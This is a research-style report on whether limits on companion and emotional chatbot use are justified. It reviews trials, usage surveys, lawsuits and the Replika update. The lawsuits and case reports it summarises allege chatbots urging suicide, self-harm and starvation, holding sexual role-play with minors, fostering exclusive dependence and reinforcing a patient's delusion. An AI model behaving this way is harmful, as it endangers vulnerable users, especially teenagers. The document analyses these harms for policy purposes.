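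This counts against the idea that a chatbot limited to specific tasks is safe. A teenager who takes an algebra problem to a homework tutor might otherwise have taken it to an older sister, and a tutor that sticks to algebra replaces that conversation as completely as a chatty one does. If the explanation that Zhao and colleagues favour is right, limits on friendship and romance would not reduce this source of loneliness. Duration limits would, but they would also restrict the homework help.

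The effect is small and could be partly an artefact. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI while the comparison group could earn less than $6. More of the two-week group completed the main study's final survey (86%, against 74% of the comparison group), though an analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People deeply attached to a chatbot might have refused, and they are the most likely to suffer when a service withdraws it. Deng and colleagues reported a rise in depression when companion users stopped for a week, but this is weak evidence of harm because everyone in that study stopped at the same time, with no comparison group that continued.

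### Chatbots built for therapy

The trials with the most favourable results tested chatbots designed as treatment. The best known tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on conversations modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the others went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list, on a scale that runs to 27. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in.

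*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app meant to prevent problems, on American college students for six weeks. The app improved their well-being relative to that of students who did not receive it. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such interest.

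In another trial, reported by ReachMD, people who used a conversational AI had anxiety scores after 12 weeks that were 2.17 points lower than those of people in face-to-face therapy and 2.15 points lower than those of a control group. This suggests that face-to-face therapy did no more for anxiety than the control condition, although therapy usually does better. The therapists' sessions may have been too few or badly suited to these patients, in which case the chatbot outperformed unusually ineffective therapy. Its advantage over the control group, which also included a two-point difference in depression, is easier to believe.

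These products differ from free-form chat used as therapy, though the two are easily confused. Therabot's users could type whatever they liked, but it had a limited purpose, and its designers chose its methods and arranged for people to monitor it. A general-purpose assistant used in place of a therapist lacks all three. In the trials by Kirk and Luettgau, people who discussed personal troubles with a general-purpose model showed no improvement in well-being relative to people who discussed something else.

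The trials differed in their participants and comparison groups, so their results don't establish that bounded products work and free-form chat does not. Therabot's patients began with serious symptoms and had plenty of room to improve, while most people in the British trials were fairly well at the start. It is also easier to show a benefit over a waiting list than over a pleasant conversation about hobbies, which gives people attention and something to do. To find out whether the design or the supervision matters, researchers would have to give similar patients either a therapy product or an ordinary assistant, with equal monitoring, and follow both groups.

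For now, the trials are a reason not to ban all therapeutic use, because a blanket ban would remove the products with the best evidence along with those that have hardly any. An exception for tested and supervised products, such as California's exemption for regulated medical devices, fits the evidence better. The trials do not show that a general-purpose assistant can safely replace such a product, or that a depressed person with no therapist would be better off if the assistant refused to talk.

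### Teenagers, long use and rare harms

Almost everyone in these trials was an adult, although most of the limits that companies and legislators have adopted are for people under 18. The first-year university students were the closest in age, but they had recently left home and were surrounded by new people their own age. A 14-year-old has less freedom to find other company and less practice at judging whether a relationship is good for them. Teenagers could be more sensitive to a chatbot's warmth than the adults in Kirk's trial, or they could tire of it sooner. Zhao's method is a practical way to find out, because paying teenagers to stop using a chatbot for two weeks raises fewer ethical problems than assigning them a chatbot companion.

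The longest of the main experiments lasted about a month, which may be too short. In Zhao's study, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from giving it up, but how much time they spent on AI each day made no difference. Years of habit may have effects that four weeks of assigned chats cannot reproduce. Early adopters may also differ from other people in some way that the study did not measure.

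Participants in a trial also have more protection than ordinary users. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout, and Luettgau and colleagues filtered the replies and told everyone how to find mental-health support. These precautions are right, but they make the worst outcomes even less likely to appear in a trial.

Such outcomes would rarely appear anyway, because the trials are too small. Suppose that one user in 10,000 suffers a severe crisis because of a chatbot. A trial of 2,302 people would have about a 79% chance of including no such case. At the same rate, 80,000 of the estimated 800 million people using ChatGPT at the time of Luettgau's trial would suffer a crisis. If a scope limit cut the rate from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, an experiment would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

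## Where risky use is concentrated, from usage records and surveys

A crisis that affects one user in 10,000 will rarely turn up in a trial, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can look for it in their conversations. Company records and surveys can also show who has risky conversations and on which products. Legislators need this information to decide whom a limit should cover. These sources are much worse at showing whether the chatbot caused a user's problems.

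### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The largest count comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of three problems, including exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even tiny percentages represented many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated those numbers for the first two rows of the table.

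| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week. The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

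OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially, since a detector for a rare problem produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector finds 90% of attached users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If 0.05% of users were attached, it would still flag about 0.15% of all users, and about two thirds of those would be false alarms. The detector could also miss people who never mention their attachment. OpenAI gave no error rates, so the true number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

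A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people have the problem over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of attachment every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. Emotional dependence probably lasts longer than a suicidal crisis, so equal weekly figures for the two may mean very different yearly totals.

The message figures help explain why a content filter would find few signs of attachment. Attachment appears in 0.15% of users but only 0.03% of messages, which is a fifth of the rate. So if an ordinary user sends 30 messages a week, the average attached user sends six that are flagged. An attached user probably sends far more than 30 in total, and most of them would look like anyone else's.

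OpenAI did not break its estimates down by age, time spent or length of conversation, so they don't show whether a limit on minors or a daily cap would reach the users they count. The estimates also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, since someone planning suicide may tell a chatbot for the same reasons they might tell a friend, and a good reply could help.

### How many young people confide in a chatbot?

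Survey figures range from 12% to 72%, mainly because the questions differ. The highest is from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) states that the questionnaire told respondents this could include using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion, so a teenager who had once chatted to ChatGPT about their day could answer yes. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* states that about a third had used a companion for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversation, and 13% used one daily.

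The Pew Research Center asked about narrower uses and found that 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Pew polled 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025, shortly before Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from minors.

The broadest study, by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab, surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of those with companions did not think especially highly of them, and a medium rating was the most common in most countries. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend called the relationship high quality, however, compared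 with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those with AI companions must have had human friends too.

None of these figures measures how many people are at risk. The 68% includes anyone who asks a chatbot every night whether life is worth living, as well as anyone who asks one how to apologise to a friend.

### A small group of frequent users

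Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) shows how unevenly emotional use is spread. In its March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of AI users did so daily, while 8% did so weekly, 10% monthly and 14% less often.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how concentrated this use is, assuming that the daily group talks about feelings with AI on 30 days a month, the weekly group on eight, the monthly group on two, and the rest once every four months. The daily group, 5% of young AI users, would then account for about 63% of the days of such use, added up across users. Its share of the time spent could be higher if daily users also have longer conversations, which the survey did not ask about.

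When asked whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Children who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten were more likely to choose a chatbot (16%) than those who rated it at nine or ten (2%). One in four children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

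Surgo Health, a research company, called the heaviest AI users in a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 "emotionally entangled superusers". According to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, they included young people who had experienced bullying, violence at home or belittling by their parents. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that worked on the survey, reported in *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* that 12% of respondents had used generative AI for their mental health. Of these, 65% said they did so because they had nobody they trusted to confide in.

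A daily cap would therefore mostly affect a small group, as its supporters intend, but many of them are among the people with the fewest alternatives. A ban on emotional conversation would also affect this group most, but it would extend to the much larger number of people who confide in a chatbot a few times a year.

How often children use AI is a poor way to identify this group. Common Sense Media reported that 29% of young AI users showed at least one sign of dependency, rising to 52% among daily users. But the signs included trouble starting or finishing homework without AI, which may be a problem at school but has little to do with attachment. Only 11% of young AI users agreed with the one statement about feeling understood.

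### Emotional use keeps rising past 18

Older teenagers confide in AI more than younger children do. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 39% at 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 and 17. Older children are also more likely to use AI, and as shares of all children in each age group, the figures are about 23%, 35% and 44%.

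The rise seems to continue into early adulthood. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's legislative commission on technology and science, cites a survey by RAND and Harvard researchers in which 13.1% of young Americans had used generative AI for mental-health advice. Among those aged 18 and over, the share was 22.2%. O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 20% of American adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the rate for all adults. A limit that ends at 18 therefore stops applying at about the age when this kind of use is most common.

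Legislators may still have good reason to draw the line there, because the same conversation could more easily harm younger users, but the evidence for this is thin. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust what AI companions told them. Its 2026 survey found no steady trend by age in the share of chatbot users who had seen something unsuitable: 16% of the youngest group, 13% of the middle group and 21% of the oldest. The American Psychological Association, quoted by JCOTS, cautions that "age is not a foolproof marker for maturity". For example, a shy 19-year-old who has just moved away from home may be at greater risk than a sociable 15-year-old.

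### What young people do on Character.AI

Much of the activity on companion apps is play. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied discussions among 4,172 members of Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat service. Half were aged 13 to 17, about 62% were female or non-binary, and 59% created their own characters. The researchers identified three motives among members: regulating emotions, experimenting creatively and working out who they are. They sorted the characters into seven types, including the Soother, the Narrator, the Trickster and the Dark Soul.

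Play makes risky use harder to filter and to study. Users may write as an invented person, so a message about despair could express a character's feelings rather than their own. Blake and colleagues note that Anthropic's classifiers often labelled *Dungeons & Dragons* role-play as harmful, and suggest that some studies of chatbot harm have mistaken teasing or trolling for distress. But they point out that the boy at the centre of the first lawsuit against Character.AI used a fantasy role-play for deeply personal conversations. In the hypothetical case of the lonely 15-year-old, the ship's navigator starts as a Narrator and becomes closer to a Soother, although the app and character stay the same.

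Membership of the Discord group suggests that minors may also be overrepresented among the most committed users. Character.AI said that minors made up about a tenth of its users, but they made up half of this group. If both figures are right, a minor was about nine times as likely as an adult user to join it. Discord attracts young people anyway, and some minors may have told Character.AI they were adults, so the real difference in commitment could be much smaller.

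Blake and colleagues cite several figures for time spent on Character.AI: a company average of 75 minutes a day, a co-founder's estimate of about two hours, and anecdotes of 14-year-olds who spent more than seven hours in a day. Averages don't show how many people a two-hour cap would affect, because with a mean of 75 minutes, the share of users above two hours could be close to zero or as high as 62%. Character.AI could calculate the share from its logs.

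Smaller studies describe how casual use can become obsessive or more intimate. JCOTS summarises an analysis of 318 Reddit posts by self-described teenagers who used Character.AI. Some started using it for creative play or emotional support, then became obsessive, lost sleep and saw their grades fall. In another study, which lasted six months, participants often started with a practical task and drifted into more intimate conversation. Neither study shows how often this happens.

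### What users gain

A later RAND survey found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had asked chatbots for mental-health advice, up from 13.1% a year before (HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026)). About 43% of these users asked for it at least monthly. MedBound Times' *1 in 5 U.S. Youths Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* reports that 91.7% described the advice as helpful. That would be about 7.5 million people, far more than any estimate of how many have been harmed.

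Satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit, because people also tend to like a chatbot that flatters them, as Ibrahim and colleagues' trial showed. The RAND survey's researchers cautioned that helpful-sounding advice may not be clinically sound. The survey answers still have some value, because a teenager who cannot judge whether a suggestion met a clinical standard can tell whether it calmed them down before an exam.

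Some benefits involve other people. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of young AI users had practised conversations or social skills with AI. In its 2025 survey, nearly 40% of those who used companions said they had used skills from those chats in real relationships. Chatbots also refer some children to human help. Of those who had discussed their feelings with one, 39% said it had told them where to find mental-health support, and the share was 48% among those who were often or sometimes lonely. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Powell (2026) reported a survey researcher's view that chatbots might help make up for the shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound.

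Secrecy makes the benefit harder to judge. About 63% of those in the RAND survey who sought advice had told nobody. Some probably chose a chatbot only because it would not tell their parents. But secrecy also means that no adult can notice when the advice is bad. Requiring a parent's consent would fix that, but it would drive away those who came for privacy.

### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

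Children who use AI more often are lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used AI less often or never. Average happiness was 7.9 out of 10 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI. These comparisons cover AI of every kind, including homework tools and search summaries.

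A modest difference in who takes up AI could produce the whole pattern. By the survey's figures, about 29% of lonely children used AI daily, against 20% of the others. Lonely children may turn to AI a little more because they have free evenings and nobody to ask about homework, which could produce this gap even if AI had no effect on loneliness. The same gap could also appear if AI made some children lonely, or if something else caused both loneliness and AI use. For example, a child with no trusted adult nearby might be lonelier and also ask a chatbot more questions.

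Surveys of emotional use have the same uncertainty. The Jed Foundation questioned more than 5,500 students in 21 American schools and districts. Those who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The question almost guarantees this result, because students who are never in distress cannot use AI while distressed. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, said the data could not show whether the AI use or the mental health problems came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks preliminary evidence suggests both that unhappy children seek out AI and that AI may then make their problems worse. Gallup's researchers were equally cautious about the link they found between AI friendship and loneliness.

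Whether a cap would help these children or only take away some company depends on whether their chatbot use causes their difficulties or results from them. This may differ between children, or change from month to month for the same child. Randomised trials have so far tested this mainly in adults.

JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population. It attributed this to the newness of the technology and the many other influences on a person's life, and noted that many studies are short or use unrepresentative samples. It still recommended legislation, arguing that some users have suffered extreme harm, that companies hold the data needed to study it, and that governments waited too long for conclusive research on social media. These are reasonable grounds for acting before the evidence is complete. They support making companies publish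 data more strongly than they support any particular limit on conversation, because better data would be useful whether or not chatbot design turns out to cause harm.

### How much would each limit reach?

Most people who confide in chatbots are adults, and most use general-purpose assistants, so a limit on minors' use of companion apps reaches very few of them. In the United States, Pew found that 12% of teenagers and 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. With about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 and 265 million adults, that is roughly 2.5 million teenagers and 26.5 million adults, so teenagers are about 9% of the total. Their share would rise to nearly a quarter if we counted every teenager who has ever discussed feelings with AI, as Common Sense Media did, but that mixes a broad question for teenagers with a narrower one for adults.

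The best figure on which products people use comes from the UK AI Security Institute. According to JCOTS, it found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship. The table is based on the assumption that this share is the same in the United States and at every age.

| Who and what the limit covers | Share of emotional-support users reached |
|---|---|
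| Teenagers on companion apps | 0.4% |
| Everyone on companion apps | 5% |
| Teenagers on any chatbot | 9% |

Teenagers may favour companion apps more than adults do. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots and 9% used Character.AI, so about one in seven teenage chatbot users used Character.AI. Applying that ratio to emotional support raises the figure in the first row to about 1.2%, which is still very small.

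These figures are shares of people, and risk may be distributed quite differently. JCOTS describes a 2025 test of 25 chatbots in which researchers posed as adolescents in a health crisis. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. Companion users may also talk for longer. If a group makes up a share s of users and each member faces r times the risk of other users, the group accounts for sr / (sr + 1 − s) of the harm.

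If companion apps have 5% of users, they would account for about 17% of the harm if their users ran four times the risk, roughly the ratio of the two failure rates in that test. They would account for half if the risk were 19 times as high. Teenagers, at 9% of users, would need to run about ten times an adult's risk to account for half. Nobody has published a good estimate of the relative risk for either group. A multiple of four seems plausible for companion apps. A multiple of 19 would also require their users to spend several times as long in risky conversation, which is possible for the heaviest users but less plausible for the average one.

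A legislator who wants to protect children may reasonably ignore adult use, but the choice of which products to cover still matters. ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot in Pew's survey of teenagers, used by 59%, and a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds found that 78% preferred it as their companion. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, and 24% named a Google product. JCOTS quotes one of the British researchers, who warns that a policy confined to companion products "will miss most of the actual use".

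This is the main empirical objection to the exemption that technology companies want for general-purpose assistants. New York's law already covers those assistants, and California's probably covers some of them. JCOTS goes further and concludes that legislators should not distinguish companions from other chatbots. But its own evidence on crisis responses suggests the distinction is still somewhat useful, since a regulator with limited staff might reasonably inspect companion apps first.

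Homework limits are harder to assess with these figures, because children use the same assistant for schoolwork and for comfort. Nearly two thirds of the students in the Jed Foundation's survey used AI for both. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he used chatbots to write practice questions for tests. Before one of his first chemistry tests, he was so afraid of failing that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

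## What lawsuits and clinical case reports show

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that within months it became his closest confidant, and they blame it for his death by suicide in April 2025. Lawsuits like theirs can show how one person's conversations developed over weeks or months, which surveys and company statistics cannot. But most of this evidence comes from families or state officials who are trying to win a case, and the companies dispute much of it.

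### A homework assistant becomes a confidant

Raine's parents filed their complaint in San Francisco in August 2025. By their account, he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by the following March. They say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet the conversations continued.

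OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated the terms of use by evading its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it.

By either side's figures, the software often detected the danger. A more sensitive filter would have made little difference unless OpenAI had also changed how it responded to flags, for instance by alerting a parent.

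A ban on companion apps would not have covered this case, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. A rule against encouraging emotional dependence, like the one OpenAI later wrote for teenagers, would have applied. A two-hour cap would have roughly halved his use by March. A chatbot confined to homework would have declined the personal conversations from the start, but it might not have made any of the referrals OpenAI cites. Nobody can know whether he would then have confided in a person, another chatbot or no one.

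### Two children on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, was 14 when he began role-playing with *Game of Thrones* characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, eight months after he died by suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate case against the company, summarises her allegations. Within a month or two, he had become withdrawn, and he then had trouble at school and received new diagnoses of anxiety and a mood disorder. Garcia alleges that the chatbots had sexual conversations with him, encouraged him to devote himself only to them and echoed his suicidal thoughts.

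Some of the evidence predates the lawsuit. In his journal, Setzer wrote that he could not go a day without the character he had fallen in love with. According to the police report, he was chatting with it just before he died. These records are good evidence of how attached he was, but not of what he would have done without the app.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. She was feeling isolated when she began confiding in a chatbot called Hero, according to the lawsuit described in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). They talked daily for three months (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209*). Hero told her it loved her, and other characters had sexual conversations with her. Her parents told CBS News that they had carefully monitored her online life but had never heard of the app. Parental controls that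 they had to switch on would therefore not have helped them, but a default limit might have.

The CBS programme *60 Minutes* found that Peralta had mentioned her suicidal intentions 55 times, and that the app never told her parents or sought help. If misses were independent, a filter that caught only one such mention in ten would have had a 99.7% chance of catching at least one. Her case therefore supports basic crisis detection as much as it supports limiting conversation. A ban on romance would have removed the sexual role-play, but Hero could still have acted as a loyal friend who was always available.

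On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line, too late to help either child. The company already displayed a disclaimer that its characters were not real people, but Setzer became attached anyway.

Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, but said it played no role in developing the products. Garcia's case was one of five that Character.AI agreed to settle, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Kentucky's complaint, filed the same week, also cites five private suits, including the one by Peralta's parents, so theirs probably settled too. Because of the settlements,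 no trial will test whether the chatbots caused these deaths.

### Kentucky's evidence from inside the company

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026 in a complaint with many details blacked out, and filed an unredacted version in October. According to internal company figures in that version, people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18 (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). That is about a tenth, the same share the company gave publicly for its users. But the state alleges that until late 2025 the company accepted whatever birthdate a user typed, so the true share of minors was probably higher.

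The unredacted filing also describes replies from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. In March 2025 one user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had urged them to kill themselves. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's Office, the help centre's reply was automated. By then, the company had improved its detection of harmful messages and restricted minors to characters that its staff had reviewed. Horwitz noted that the circumstances of the quoted chats were unclear and that the filing did not give every user's age.

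A content filter should have caught these replies, because each was harmful on its own. They support restricting open-ended chat only if the company could not make its filter good enough. The filing does not establish how often the filter failed. Kentucky cites a press report that users spent more than two billion minutes a month chatting on the service. If each exchange took two minutes, the service sent about a billion replies a month, and a filter that missed one harmful reply in every million replies would still let through 1,000 a month.

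Character.AI had reason to expect that people would use its product for emotional support. In January 2023, its co-founder Noam Shazeer said publicly that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed".

Character.AI said in January that it was reviewing Kentucky's allegations and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for minors (WKMS, 2026). Kentucky argues in its complaint that the company could reverse this voluntary measure at any time. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of 40 attorneys general raised the same concern with the court (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026)). Among other conditions, they want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. Only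 Kentucky had sued the company by then.

### Adults, delusions and medical advice

When Character.AI announced its ban for minors, Meetali Jain, the plaintiffs' lawyer, predicted that the next wave of cases would focus on adults (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)). Several such cases have followed. In summer 2026, a Californian man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

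By mid-October, Jain's organisation, working with other lawyers, had filed about 16 suits against OpenAI, and many of them were part of a single coordinated proceeding in California (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of the newest concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)). Eight state attorneys general sued the same week, arguing that OpenAI misled the public about safety and used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm, since it also depends on how many lawyers are looking for clients.

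Psychiatrists have less reason than litigants to blame a company. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had been using it intensively, sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants. The doctors read her chat logs and found that its replies had encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but relapsed three months later.

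In pharmacology, if a side effect returns when a patient takes a drug again, that is good evidence that the drug caused it. This patient had gone back to heavy chatbot use before her relapse, but she had also stopped her antipsychotics and restarted the stimulants. Any of these changes could explain the relapse. The case suggests that a chatbot can contribute to a delusion in someone already at risk, but it is not evidence that a chatbot would do so in a rested person who was not taking stimulants.

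Some alleged harms do not involve companionship. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A time cap or a ban on romance would not address such a case. A rule against chatbots planning medical treatment would, but California's new ban on chatbots treating users protects only children.

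### Which limits would have applied?

The table compares the four cases with the most detail. Much of the information about the teenagers comes from their families' lawsuits.

| | Setzer | Peralta | Raine | Psychiatric patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 14 | 13 | 16 | 26 |
| Product | Character.AI | Character.AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| How use began | Role-play | Confiding while isolated | Schoolwork | Everyday tasks and questions about her brother |
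| Length and intensity | About ten months, eventually daily | Three months, daily | Seven months, nearly four hours a day by March | Intensive use with little sleep |
| Relationship | Romantic | Friendship, with romance and sexual role-play | Confidant | Neither romantic nor therapeutic |
| Filters and warnings | Disclaimer only | No alert to parents | 377 flags and over 100 referrals | No effective safeguard described |
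| Limits that would have applied | Romance ban, exclusion of minors | Romance ban, exclusion of minors | Rule on dependence, time cap | Time cap, if it covered adults |
| Legal position | Settled | Probably settled | OpenAI denies responsibility | No lawsuit described |

Only withdrawing open-ended chat from everyone would clearly have covered all four cases. A romance ban would have covered only Setzer and Peralta, the two children on Character.AI. A two-hour daily cap would have restricted Raine, but nobody has published reliable daily totals for Setzer or Peralta, so it is unclear whether the cap would have restricted them. Excluding minors from companion apps would have covered Setzer and Peralta if the service had identified them as minors, but it would not have covered either of the ChatGPT users.

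Even a limit that applied to the user might not have prevented the harm. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her son developed paranoia and daily panic attacks, stopped eating and harmed himself during months of using Character.AI. When she took his phone to look for an explanation, he attacked her. His reaction suggests that a sudden cut-off could be dangerous for someone already in crisis, though it does not prove that he was addicted to the chatbot, since many teenagers would be furious to have their messages read.

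### What a case can establish

A well-documented case can prove that a course of events is possible. Setzer's journal is strong evidence that a teenager can fall in love with a character he knows is software. If the Raines' account of how their son's use began is accurate, a teenager can start using a chatbot for homework and end up confiding in it.

Showing that the chatbot caused a death is much harder. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, Pew's survey suggests that about one in eight teenagers who died by suicide would have confided in one, and probably more, because unhappy teenagers are more likely to do so. Finding such conversations on a phone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death. The chatbot's replies matter more, especially if they encouraged suicide or discouraged the person from telling anyone.

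It also matters whether a person's problems began before they used the chatbot. Garcia alleges that her son declined soon after he started using the app. Peralta already felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero, but the Kentucky complaint says she withdrew further from friends and family afterwards. OpenAI says Raine's difficulties began before he used ChatGPT. In any of these cases, a chatbot could still have made an existing problem worse, and a court could hold the company partly responsible without finding that its chatbot was the only cause.

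Both sides also choose what to quote. A family's lawyers look for the worst replies among thousands, while OpenAI counted referrals to help, which leaves out what the replies around them said. If a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend, that person has no reason to sue, so the conversation rarely becomes public.

A case-control study would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask for permission to analyse the complete chat histories of several hundred teenagers treated after a suicidal crisis and a similar number with equally severe depression but no crisis. If the first group had spent much more time in long or romantic conversations before the crisis, that would strengthen the case for limiting such conversations. The researchers would have to account for the possibility that people talk more as a crisis approaches. The companies would also have to hand over records that so far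 have mostly emerged through litigation.

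## What happened when services withdrew free-form chat

Replika removed erotic role-play for all its users in February 2023, and Character.AI ended free-form chat for minors in November 2025. Because people were already having these conversations, their well-being before and after the change can be compared. A case history cannot show how someone would have fared if the service had ended the conversations earlier. There is good evidence that Replika's users were upset in the weeks after the change, but hardly any evidence about whether either group was better or worse off months later, which matters more in judging a safety measure.

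### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, in every country. Users could still talk about anything else for as long as they liked. Without any warning from the company, companions that had flirted with users the day before began replying "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

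De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used automated classifiers to sort them by mood.

| Reddit posts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
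| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change. Over the same weeks of 2022 it fell by one point, and it also fell around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise. A review, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, describes the effect as lasting nearly a month. It may have lasted much longer, because negative posts were still unusually common when the data ended on 28 February.

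The evidence of psychological harm is weaker than the evidence of anger. The researchers found the 63 posts by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone". Of the 100 posts they read that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental-health struggle, although nearly all of those 34 blamed changes in the companion. The number of posts also quadrupled after the change, so many of the people posting then had probably not posted before. Still, forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide-prevention lines.

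On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Replika let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including erotic role-play. Newer users stayed under the restriction. To test whether such an offer helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold towards them. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their expected grief at 51 if the change was final and 39 if they could go back. People who imagined an update that changed nothing scored 8. The option to return therefore reduced expected grief by about a quarter, though actual grief may differ.

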